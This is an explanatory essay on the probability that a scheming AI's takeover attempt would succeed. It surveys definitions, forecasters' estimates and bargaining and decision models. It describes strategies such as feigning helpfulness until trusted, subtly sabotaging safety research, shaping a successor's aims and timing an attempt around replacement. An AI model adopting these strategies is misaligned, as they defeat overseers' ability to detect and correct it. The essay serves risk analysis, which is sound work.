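# If a scheming AI attempted a takeover, how likely would it be to succeed?

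## What is a takeover attempt, and when has it succeeded?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take control of the future away from humanity. None has happened, and experts disagree about how likely or how severe one would be, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. People who worry about a takeover usually argue that companies will build very capable AI systems, that some of those systems will have aims their developers never intended, that some will try to gain power in pursuit of those aims, and that they will succeed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out a similar chain of premises. The last step raises the question of how likely AI systems would be to succeed if they tried. Published estimates range from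 under 1% to 95%. Much of that spread is real disagreement about the world, but some of it may come from people estimating the probability of different events.

The takeover attempt that causes most concern would come from a scheming AI, which hides misaligned aims (aims its developers did not intend) and behaves well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes schemers from a milder kind of cheat, an AI that understands how it is being trained and behaves well simply because that earns a high score. The two can look the same during training, so good behaviour there is weak evidence about what a schemer would do with a real chance to take power.

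### The success probability

The success probability is the chance of takeover given that AI systems make an attempt, written P(success | attempt), where the bar reads "given". If takeover requires an attempt, the overall risk is a product:

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Someone who thinks a takeover attempt has a 20% chance of happening, and a 30% chance of succeeding if it does, should put the probability of takeover at 6%. (Figures without a source, here and below, are only illustrative.) A person can think takeover is unlikely because they doubt that AI systems will ever attempt it, and still think that an attempt would almost certainly succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for a loss of control: AI systems with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives them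 the opportunity. Conditioning on an attempt takes the propensity as given and leaves capability and opportunity uncertain. They aren't fully independent of the attempt, though, because an AI that can choose when to act may wait for a good opportunity.

The probability of success "given an attempt" also depends on whether it covers one attempt or several. If ten independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Two people who agree on the facts could therefore give estimates that differ eightfold if one means a single attempt and the other means all ten.

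In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith uses "take-over success probability" for the AI's own estimate of its chances, which it uses to decide whether to try. An outside forecaster's estimate may be quite different, because the AI may know things the forecaster doesn't, or may be wrong.

### What counts as an attempt

A takeover attempt is a course of action that an AI chooses partly because it expects the action to help AI systems take control from humanity. This definition is adapted from Carlsmith's, under which an AI is trying to take over if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. An accident does not count, however destructive it is. An AI that quietly sabotages a safety test so that a later model will keep its aims has joined an attempt, even if it expects no power for itself.

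Whether an AI's theft of computing power is part of a takeover attempt depends on its purpose. Suppose an instance (one running copy of an AI model) diverts some of a company's processors to its own use. If it only wants to finish a task faster, this is theft but not a takeover attempt. The theft is part of an attempt if it is the first step in a plan with thousands of other instances to disable their overseers and seize control. Carlsmith notes that many takeover scenarios could begin roughly like the first case, with AI systems that want somewhat more freedom or resources, or better odds of survival, and only later aim at control.

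The success rate depends heavily on what a forecaster counts as an attempt and as a success. Suppose there are 100 attempted thefts of processors, and 90 succeed. Ten of the 100 are first steps in separate coordinated bids for control, and one of those bids ends in takeover. The success rate is 90% if the theft itself is the goal, 1% if every attempted theft counts as a takeover attempt, and 10% if only the coordinated bids count. The last figure is the relevant one. The thefts that people catch still matter because each may serve as a warning shot, meaning a detected and contained case of misaligned behaviour that alerts people to the danger.

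### What counts as success

An AI takeover has succeeded when nearly all humans have permanently lost control over the future to AI systems, whether or not anyone has died. A dictator who conquers the world with obedient AI does not meet this definition, because control has passed to a human. Most of the definition's other terms also need to be justified.

Of the words in the definition, "permanently" lowers the estimate the most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and bases its whole scheme for responding to incidents on the difference between those two outcomes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found that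 official definitions differ on whether the loss is permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that it is, while other definitions refer to the absence of any clear path back. Their own scale runs from a "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which is hard but possible to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as an event can be.

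Suppose AI systems seize a continent's data centres and power grids and hold them for eight months, until engineers and soldiers cut them off with terrible losses. That is a loss of control under the "extremely costly" wording, and a bounded one on the scale of Stix and colleagues. It is not a takeover, because people noticed the AI systems' unintended power-seeking and stopped it, which Carlsmith calls correction. If 30 of 100 attempts got that far and people reversed 20 of them, the success rate would be 30% if any such loss of control counted as success, but 10% if only a takeover did.

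Permanence is hard to judge because nobody can observe it at the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a workable test. Humanity is permanently disempowered when it has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Applying the test means checking whether people still have such a means, such as a military that people still control or the ability to replace the AI systems with others.

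The phrase "to AI systems" is deliberately plural. Much of the older discussion imagined a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A world where one system or group is far ahead of the rest is called unipolar. In a multipolar world, several are comparable, and humans can lose without any one AI winning. Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) gives an example in which the leading model at one company goes rogue, people turn to the leading model at a second company for help, and that model then goes rogue too, without any agreement between them. The two models might compete and trade forever without either ruling alone, but this still counts as a takeover under the definition used here if people never regain control. A forecaster can therefore consistently give any particular system a 2% chance of ruling alone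 and AI systems as a group a far higher chance of taking over.

For this reason, Carlsmith prefers the term "loss of control" to "AI takeover" in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, and compares AI systems to our own species. Humans became the dominant species even though no human group rules the world and none coordinated a plan for human dominance. The comparison supports a broad definition of success, but it fits the definition of an attempt less well, since early humans had no plan to dominate anything. The probability of success given an attempt applies only if at least some of the AI systems are aiming at control.

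### What humanity would lose

"Control over the future" is the vaguest phrase in the definition. The most careful treatment of it is *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a philosophy paper on what it would mean for AI systems to gain power and for people to lose it.

Bales starts from two notions of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. It can be harmless, as when a basketball coach runs a team with the players' consent and for their good. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate. Power to do things is the ability to take a broad range of actions. People suffer incapacitation when they lose the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. Bales also includes disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

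Domination and incapacitation can occur separately. An AI that grew rich and hired people on good terms would have some power over them but might improve their daily lives. Domination might also be temporary. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. An AI that became stronger than that might have no further reason to control anyone. Takeover, as defined above, is permanent disenfranchisement. It may involve domination and incapacitation, but neither is necessary or sufficient.

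On this analysis, AI systems could gain great power without humans losing theirs. Domination always has a loser, but someone can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence while patients gain health. An AI could therefore be enormously rich and capable without having taken over anything. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and he considers the existing case for those speculative.

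One of Bales's examples is a borderline case. Humanity keeps most of Earth and a flourishing society on it, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way, leaving people with no say in nearly everything that will ever happen. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment. Carlsmith would not count rogue control of only a fraction of civilisation as a full loss of control. Read literally, the definition of takeover includes this case, because humanity loses almost all of the future. Including it should somewhat raise the estimated probability of success, because AI systems could reach this outcome without defeating humanity on Earth. Bales suggests that they might settle for it because people still had weapons destructive enough to deter an attack.

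AI systems could take over without causing extinction, by holding all effective power over a living population. An argument that they could take power therefore does not show that they would or could kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, with literal human extinction around 25% likely. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separating the two outcomes. They point out that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so an extinction argument must also explain why survival and adaptation fail everywhere. People often confuse evidence about one outcome with evidence about the other. Stix and colleagues, for instance, describe their strict category in terms of extinction and leave human disempowerment out of scope, so a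 permanent takeover that killed no one has no clear place on their scale.

### Force, deceit and lawful gains

AI systems could take over by openly attacking or threatening people. They could also do it by deceit, falsifying safety results or manipulating officials until resistance is hopeless. Carlsmith expects the typical case to be flagrant, meaning that almost anyone watching would see that something had gone horribly wrong.

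Lawful accumulation of influence is harder to classify. An AI might legally earn money, win contracts, lobby for favourable rules and become indispensable to government offices. In the comments on Carlsmith's framework, one reader limited a sceptical argument to violent or unlawful takeover, saying that this is what most people mean by "takeover". Another replied with the example of AI systems that legally get permission for factories whose waste heat boils the oceans. The reply seems right about the definition, since people could lose everything even if every step were legal.

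But not every lawful gain of power counts as a takeover. Carlsmith excludes power that people hand over voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, to AI systems that never go rogue, and Greenblatt excludes power that AI systems acquire by trade if they largely keep their side of the deals. Lawful influence does count when a scheming AI collects it as part of a hidden plan for control, because the people who gave it that influence had a false impression of its aims. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, also includes under loss of control the passive ceding of control and a gradual build-up of AI influence in the economy, culture and government. These changes could end just as badly, but if no AI system chose any of them to gain control, there was no attempt, and the conditional probability does not cover them.

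### Early and late attempts

Carlsmith arranges loss-of-control scenarios by how much power the AI systems seized and how much they already had. At one extreme, a rogue AI starts in a high-security laboratory, where its only job is to take safety tests, then escapes and takes over. At the other, AI systems run companies, courts, governments and armies before they turn on the people who gave them those roles.

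Takeover attempts can also be early or late. An early attempt happens while AI is roughly at human level. A late one happens after AI is far beyond that level or already runs much of the economy. Either condition can hold without the other, since a vastly superhuman system might still be confined to a laboratory, and a society might hand its economy to AI systems no more intelligent than its human managers. Late attempts may also come after AI systems become self-sufficient, meaning they can keep their hardware, energy and supply chains going without human work.

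A single success probability with no date averages over attempts with very different chances of success. In July 2026, *Singapore Consensus 2026* judged then-current AI systems not capable enough for a loss of control, though it noted growing evidence of the component skills. Someone can accept that judgement and put the chance of success close to zero for an attempt by those systems, but close to one for an attempt made after the economy has been handed over wholesale to AI.

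The probability that a takeover attempt succeeds at a given date depends on the capability margin, which is how much more capable the attacking AI systems are than the defenders with all their institutions, tools and AI systems. It also depends on how many AI instances take part, how much they need human-run infrastructure and human helpers, what technical and governmental defences they face, and what other AI systems do, whether as rivals or as humanity's allies.

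## What probabilities have forecasters given?

Most published estimates of whether a takeover attempt would succeed are probabilities for the fifth premise of Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The fifth, which his reviewers' questionnaire calls Disempowerment, is that power-seeking by misaligned AI systems will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity by 2070. He gave this premise a probability of 40%.

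The 40% depends on a demanding set of four assumptions. The first is that companies will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand what power would do for them and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power. The second is that companies will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some of these systems, once deployed, will seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. So anyone who answers the fifth question has to assume that AI systems have already done this damage, and then judge how likely it is to escalate into a permanent loss of control.

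A trillion dollars of damage would fall far short of a takeover. Carlsmith cites damage estimates of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. He thought it far from certain that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times Katrina's, would grow into complete disempowerment, especially if AI improved gradually. He could imagine people containing a series of worsening failures in which AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure. Each failure might prompt recalls, new laws or treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to cut back on nuclear power.

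But he also saw ways this could fail. AI might improve too fast for people to learn from its failures, and developers who invested in safety might lose out to those who didn't. Misaligned systems might also behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power openly was worth the risk of detection. He wrote that "things are looking dire" by the time the damage passes a trillion dollars.

Carlsmith considered all his estimates tentative. He put the total risk at about 5%, but his estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but did not say how much each of the six premises contributed to the increase. One reader of the draft complained that Carlsmith had not argued enough for the fifth premise in particular, and had not made clear how the harm would scale up and become permanent.

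### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, asked people to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers. Eleven reviewers answered the fifth question, two of them anonymously. The table also includes their answers to the fourth question, because the two are hard to interpret separately. The last column is the product of the two answers, which is the probability that AI systems both do a trillion dollars of damage and go on to disempower humanity, if the first three premises hold.

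| Forecaster | Trillion-dollar damage | Disempowerment, given that damage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 1% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
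| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 40% | 26% |

The median of the eleven answers to the fifth question is 50%, a little above Carlsmith's own figure. This is hardly a consensus, because one funder invited the respondents and their answers cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

Nate Soares, who also reviewed the report, gave no separate number for this premise. He put 95% on existential catastrophe from misaligned systems, assuming only that companies can build such systems and that aligning them is hard. If that catastrophe requires the fifth premise to be true, his probability for the premise must be at least 95%.

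### Why the reviewers disagree

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave 20% because he thought a misaligned AI would be easier to correct than Carlsmith did. He expected it to emerge alongside many other advanced AI systems, which could help to contain it. He compared it to China, which he called a misaligned, probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, kept in check by its competitors. He argued that if an AI began to wreak havoc, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments and missiles could destroy its data centres.

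Carlsmith replied that humans could still lose out to AI systems that held each other in check. He also doubted that people would get a useful warning. To give one, an AI would have to be capable enough to frighten the world into a moratorium but not capable enough to win, and he thought that range might be narrow.

Aschenbrenner conceded that humanity would lose in two situations. One is a sudden leap by a single AI in a world otherwise like today's. The other is long, coordinated deception, in which AI systems seem harmless for years until people have put them in charge of everything, including the armies. He found the second implausible and expected most misalignment to be subtle. His 20% is therefore weak evidence about schemers, the systems most likely to attempt the kind of takeover he thought would succeed. He also counted mostly catastrophic disempowerment, so a broader definition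 would have raised his figure.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave 95%. He explained some of his pessimism in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He was discussing the total risk if advanced AI arrived by 2035, but much of his argument bears on the success step. In that case, he expected few warning shots, perhaps none, and thought capabilities would rise quickly, leaving policymakers little time to react. If warnings did come, he thought people would patch over the problems while the subject became a partisan fight.

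Kokotajlo also thought that Carlsmith's reasoning would have made nuclear winter seem too unlikely in the twentieth century, since avoiding it also depended on people noticing a danger and pulling back. Carlsmith answered that nuclear winter would not by itself permanently disempower humanity, and that even if advanced AI arrived by 2035, a quick jump to strongly superhuman systems was not guaranteed.

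Both reviewers used Covid-19 as evidence. Aschenbrenner saw excessive caution, since regulators paused a vaccine over very rare side effects and no country ran human challenge trials in 2020. He inferred that society would take extraordinary steps to shut down dangerous AI. Kokotajlo saw incompetent institutions that would handle AI just as badly. These readings are compatible, because a government can be too cautious about a new product and still respond too slowly to a spreading threat. Kokotajlo's reading seems more relevant to whether a takeover attempt would succeed. Caution might stop a company from deploying a dangerous system, but once an attempt has begun, the defenders need speed and coordination.

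They also had different timelines. Aschenbrenner gave only a 25% chance that the relevant systems would be possible by 2070, and he was optimistic about alignment partly because people would have more experience and better tools by then. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.5%. He doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent, and he wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power is useful for most goals. He has since argued, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that the case for AI risk needs a strong version of this claim and that the leading defences of the claim don't establish one.

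That objection is mainly about whether AI systems would try to take over. It can still lower an answer to Carlsmith's fifth question, because systems might grab enough resources to do a trillion dollars of damage without wanting control of everything. But if we assume an attempt, only the doubt about permanence still applies, so Thorstad's 0.5% may be lower than the chance of success he would give a deliberate attempt.

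Eli Lifland, a forecaster who gave 80%, thought Carlsmith's framing lowered estimates. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that it would be better to ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely than whether it avoids a catastrophe. The difference matters for the success step because people who defeat one takeover attempt but keep building misaligned systems will face another.

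### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also funded a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put Carlsmith's questions to superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters first made their forecasts alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could work as a team and challenge each other, and other superforecasters added their own judgements. A final round followed in May 2023, and the published figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts.

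Their median for Disempowerment was 5%, an eighth of Carlsmith's figure. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises, including 58% against his 40% for the difficulty of alignment, so they were not generally dismissive of his argument. They gave lower probabilities to what would happen next, both for a trillion dollars of damage (25% against his 65%) and for Disempowerment.

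Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust them on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also allowed for many thoughtful people putting the risk lower than he does. Still, he accepted that he had to lower his confidence a little, since higher estimates from them would have raised it.

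His first reason is weaker than it looks, as he partly acknowledged. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give familiar considerations, and good forecasters may be better at weighing them than at explaining how they did it. His second reason seems stronger, because nobody has a track record on AI takeovers, and skill at predicting elections or wars a year ahead may not carry over to them.

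It also matters how much forecasters debated their numbers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate exercise, brought together superforecasters and experts on existential risk from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One participant complained that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own group, and that forecasters put in much less effort than outsiders assumed. The complaint is a reason to check how forecasters reached their numbers, but it is not direct evidence against the Good Judgment result, which came from a different process with written reviews.

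### How these figures differ from the success probability

None of these figures is exactly the probability that a takeover attempt would succeed. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the combined effect of all misaligned power-seeking, which could include many attempts, so a forecaster may give it a far higher probability than they would give the success of a single attempt.

The premise also leaves out attempts that people stop before they do much damage. If engineers catch an AI copying itself out of a laboratory as the first step of a planned takeover, the attempt has failed without doing anything like a trillion dollars of damage. Almost any successful takeover would do that much. The premise therefore excludes many failures but almost no successes, which raises the forecasters' answers. The anonymous software engineer's answers show this most clearly. The engineer expected warning shots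 and people's responses to them to prevent most large disasters, and so gave only a 10% probability to trillion-dollar damage, but 90% to disempowerment if that protection failed.

The table's last two columns roughly correct for this. On Carlsmith's numbers, AI systems disempower humanity in 26% of the worlds where his first three premises hold. If there is at least one takeover attempt in every such world, the chance that AI systems ever succeed, given that they try, is 26%. If attempts occur in exactly the 65% of these worlds with a trillion dollars of damage, that chance is 40%. For the engineer, the same two assumptions give 9% and 90%. Across the eleven reviewers, the median is 20% on the first assumption and 50% on the second.

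The true figure could also be above this range. Some systems might do a trillion dollars of damage while seeking money or computing power, with no plan to take control. If many of the disasters were like this, there would be fewer takeover attempts than disasters, so a larger share of the attempts would have to succeed to produce the same number of takeovers.

Under the two assumptions, the superforecasters' answers imply probabilities of about 1% and 5%. These figures are approximate, because multiplying a group's median answers to separate questions may not give the probability the group would assign to the combination. The superforecasters' direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of their six medians.

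Carlsmith's conditions also cover a wide range of capabilities, from systems that beat the best humans at only some important tasks to systems far beyond people at everything. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how likely early and late attempts are to succeed, but give different overall probabilities because they expect a different mix of the two.

### Numbers since 2023

The forecasts above date from 2021 to 2023, and very few from 2025 or 2026 estimate this step alone. Newer forecasts usually estimate the total risk, which is a poor guide to the chance of success. For example, Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the total risk by 2070 at 2%, but gave 75% and 90% respectively for Disempowerment. Their totals were low because of the probabilities they gave to earlier steps.

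One recent exception is a blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The blogger put the total risk of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, but gave an 80% chance that a misaligned superintelligence could do so if people had not already shut it down after a near miss. The blogger gave a 60% chance of such a shutdown.

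Those two numbers imply different chances of success depending on which attempts count. A final attempt by a fully capable system has an 80% chance of success. If the earlier, weaker attempts count as part of the same effort, the chance falls to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Both figures assume superintelligence, so they apply to late attempts and are of little use for estimating the chance of success for AI systems near human level.

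## Would an AI attempt takeover only when it expected to win?

An AI that plans ahead can choose when to attempt a takeover, and it will tend to let bad opportunities pass. This creates a selection effect, because the attempts that happen are a biased sample of all the situations in which an AI could have tried. Since a misaligned AI wouldn't try on a typical day, its chance of winning on such a day is the wrong estimate of how likely an actual attempt is to succeed.

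But it might not wait until it expected to win, either. An AI with little to lose could reasonably gamble on a 10% chance.

### When the gamble is worth taking

Suppose an AI puts a value W on winning, L on trying and failing, and V on not trying now. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. The AI should try if that is more than V. Rearranging gives the chance of success it needs:

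p > (V − L) / (W − L)

Setting W to 1 and L to 0 makes this threshold equal to V. An AI with good prospects if it waits, say V = 0.6, acts only when its chance of winning is above 60%. If it learns that its developer will soon replace it, V might fall to 0.1, and it would then act on any chance above 10%.

Suppose the AI's opportunities have chances of success spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the AI estimates each chance correctly. With V at 0.6, it attempts takeover only when its chance of success is at least 60%, so its attempts succeed 80% of the time. With V at 0.1, they succeed 55% of the time.

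Overconfidence lowers both figures. The table shows what happens if the AI overestimates or underestimates its chances by 20 percentage points.

| The AI's judgement | V | Opportunities it takes | Attempts that succeed | Opportunities that end in takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Correct | 0.1 | 90% | 55% | 49.5% |
| 20 points too high | 0.6 | 60% | 70% | 42% |
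| 20 points too high | 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 points too low | 0.6 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 20 points too low | 0.1 | 70% | 65% | 45.5% |

The last two columns often move in opposite directions. An overconfident AI with V at 0.6 wins a smaller share of its attempts than a well-calibrated one, but it takes over more often because it makes many more attempts. A low probability of success per attempt therefore doesn't always mean a low risk of takeover.

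This result depends heavily on the assumption that the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For an early AI, they might be spread only from 0 to 20%. With V at 0.6 it would then never act, and with V at 0.1 its attempts would succeed only 15% of the time. An AI can avoid bad gambles by choosing its moment well, but that doesn't improve the best odds available to it.

### What the AI stands to gain and lose

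In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI attempting takeover is acting rationally and judges its odds at least fairly well, so it must see some realistic chance of success. How large a chance counts as realistic depends on the AI's values.

Winning is worth less to an AI if the fight would wreck the world it wants, or if it would have to share power with other AI systems that have different aims. It is also worth less if the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. These dislikes, which Carlsmith calls inhibitions, matter most when the AI has few routes to power, because an AI with many routes could probably find one it doesn't mind taking.

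He thinks the classic arguments for AI risk skip over these trade-offs because they assume that takeover would be easy. One of his examples is an AI from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that wants to make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. This might make sense if takeover were effortless and certain to work, but if there were even a 1% chance that the AI would fail and lose its paperclip, it would probably do better to leave the world alone. Here, V is almost as high as W, so the threshold is close to 100%.

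The sharpest disagreement is about V. In the comments on Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett argued that even an AI that shared none of our values could do well within the law, by selling its services and buying whatever it wanted. War is expensive, and an AI that lost one might be shut down for good. Another commenter thought peaceful alternatives would be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would barely overlap with ours.

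Barnett's argument seems sound for a world in which AI systems can own property and trust the courts to protect it. They can't today, though he suggests that an AI could campaign for the right to own its labour. Until it had that right, an AI with unusual aims would have few lawful ways to pursue them, so I expect V to be lower than he suggests.

### Waiting for people to hand over control

Carlsmith compares takeover with the best plan that doesn't involve it. But a scheming AI can also wait and try later, so V, the value of the alternative, has to include that option. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of success today and expects a 90% chance in a year, with a 20% risk that its developer replaces it before then. Waiting gives it a 72% chance of success (0.8 × 0.9), so it should wait.

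Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, said in July 2025 that in many ways the best strategy for a misaligned AI is to "do absolutely nothing". In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he said it should be as helpful and honest as it can and never give anyone a reason for suspicion. People will then put it in charge of more and more, and will make it more capable without any prompting. By the time it writes everyone's code and runs everything, the contest is "over before they start". Waiting might also end its need for human labour.

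Karnofsky thinks that if an AI waited until it expected to win, people who worry about misalignment would be in an almost impossible position. They might find hints of deception inside the model but would struggle to convince anyone if the AI had never behaved badly. On his account, takeover attempts would be rare and late, and most would succeed.

Strictly speaking, an AI that behaves well so that people will give it power has already begun its takeover attempt. The threshold for expected success applies to a later step, when the AI puts its position at risk. Suppose 100 scheming AIs wait for a good opportunity, developers replace 70 of them before they act, and 24 of the other 30 win. The success rate is 80% if only the 30 that acted count as attempts, but 24% if waiting also counts as an attempt.

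### The threat of replacement

Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Karnofsky, pointed out that an AI that waits may be replaced by a newer model with other aims. Karnofsky agreed, and said he had meant the do-nothing strategy as an idealised starting point. It works best if all the AI systems want roughly the same thing and strongly prefer each other to humans, because otherwise each one has to act before it is replaced.

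In the example above, if the AI's risk of being replaced within the year is higher than about 44%, it does better to act now on its 50% chance than to wait. An AI facing a deadline therefore tends to attempt takeover earlier, with worse odds.

A scheming AI that expects to fail may never openly attempt a takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional AI, CoCo-Q, that wants to seize power in 2028 but knows it has no reasonable chance. It never attempts a takeover and does what its developer asks, apart from some subtle sabotage of safety research. Its successor, CoCo-R, is also misaligned, and deploying it eventually leads to a takeover.

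Replacement would not threaten CoCo-Q's aims if CoCo-R happened to share them, unless CoCo-Q cares about its own survival or power. CoCo-Q could try to shape CoCo-R's training to give it the same aims. Karnofsky considers this one of the main things to watch for, since an AI facing replacement may have no better option. But it would be hard, because, as Redwood Research notes, the developer failed to align CoCo-Q, and CoCo-Q would have to succeed with CoCo-R in secret and with less feedback.

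Karnofsky wants people to put AI systems under time pressure by making progress on alignment. This could prevent the patient strategy from working, but it could also lead an AI to attempt a takeover sooner. An AI with a 30% chance of success would wait if V were 0.6 and act if V were 0.1. An early attempt is better for humanity if the AI would otherwise have waited until it had a 90% chance, but worse if people would otherwise have caught or replaced it without a fight.

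### Paying an AI not to try

People could also raise V by offering the AI something in return for cooperation. The offer would have to be large if the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper published by the research group Forethought, gives the example of such an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe for it to prefer cooperation to a takeover attempt.

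The AI would also have to believe any offer made to deter it. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives the example of an offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that people keep the promise, and the AI halves the offer's value again because it can't fully trust the evidence, the offer is worth 12.5% of all future resources to the AI. It might deter an attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not one with a 20% chance.

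*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. The AI in its main example values a few hundred dollars almost as much as the universe. In the online discussion of the paper, one defender calculated that this AI, with a salary worth $800 in total, would attempt takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.97%.

Such training would prevent most attempts, but nearly all the remaining ones would succeed. A measure that makes people safer can therefore raise the probability that an attempt succeeds. One critic in the discussion worried that cautious AI systems would accept payments until they could win, whereas a bolder AI might make a hopeless attempt that alerted everyone. The defender replied that even a bold AI would probably need a chance of more than 1% before it tried, which is a large risk to take for a warning.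 People might also dismiss the warning unless the attempt had got far.

### War as a failure to bargain

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses the bargaining model of war, a standard model in political science, to examine why AI and humanity wouldn't make a deal instead of fighting. In the model, two sides dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction d of the resources and the winner takes the rest, so a side with a chance p of winning can expect p(1 − d). If each side has a 50% chance and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect 0.4. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting.

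This is the same calculation as before, except that the damage reduces W to 0.8 and V is the AI's share in peacetime. An AI with a share of 0.4 would prefer war only if its chance of winning were above 50%.

Peace depends on the two sides roughly agreeing about who would win, and Goldstein doubts that they would. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so treat human victory as certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar problem between rival states, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles.

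Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, while people think they have a 90% chance. If the war would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over, the AI wants at least 56% of the total to settle peacefully and people want at least 72%. Those add up to 128%, so no split can satisfy both. The AI may win 70% of such wars if people are overconfident, but it will win far fewer if its own estimate is too high.

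Goldstein's other main worry is that neither side could trust the other to keep a deal. An AI that is growing stronger can demand better terms later, so people have a reason to attack while they still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that foresees this may strike first, even though its chances would improve if it could safely wait. Some compromises, such as the AI accepting an off-switch, would make the problem worse because they would weaken the AI.

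A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities and civilians because each side wants its own spared, but an AI might have no cities or civilians to protect. More destruction would make victory less valuable, so an AI would need a higher chance of success before starting a war.

Goldstein assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Without conflicting goals, the two sides would have nothing to fight over. He accepts that the model no longer applies if the AI systems are far more powerful than people, just as it doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills. A reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* commented that working out how to negotiate with humans would be only a small part of the ants' problem.

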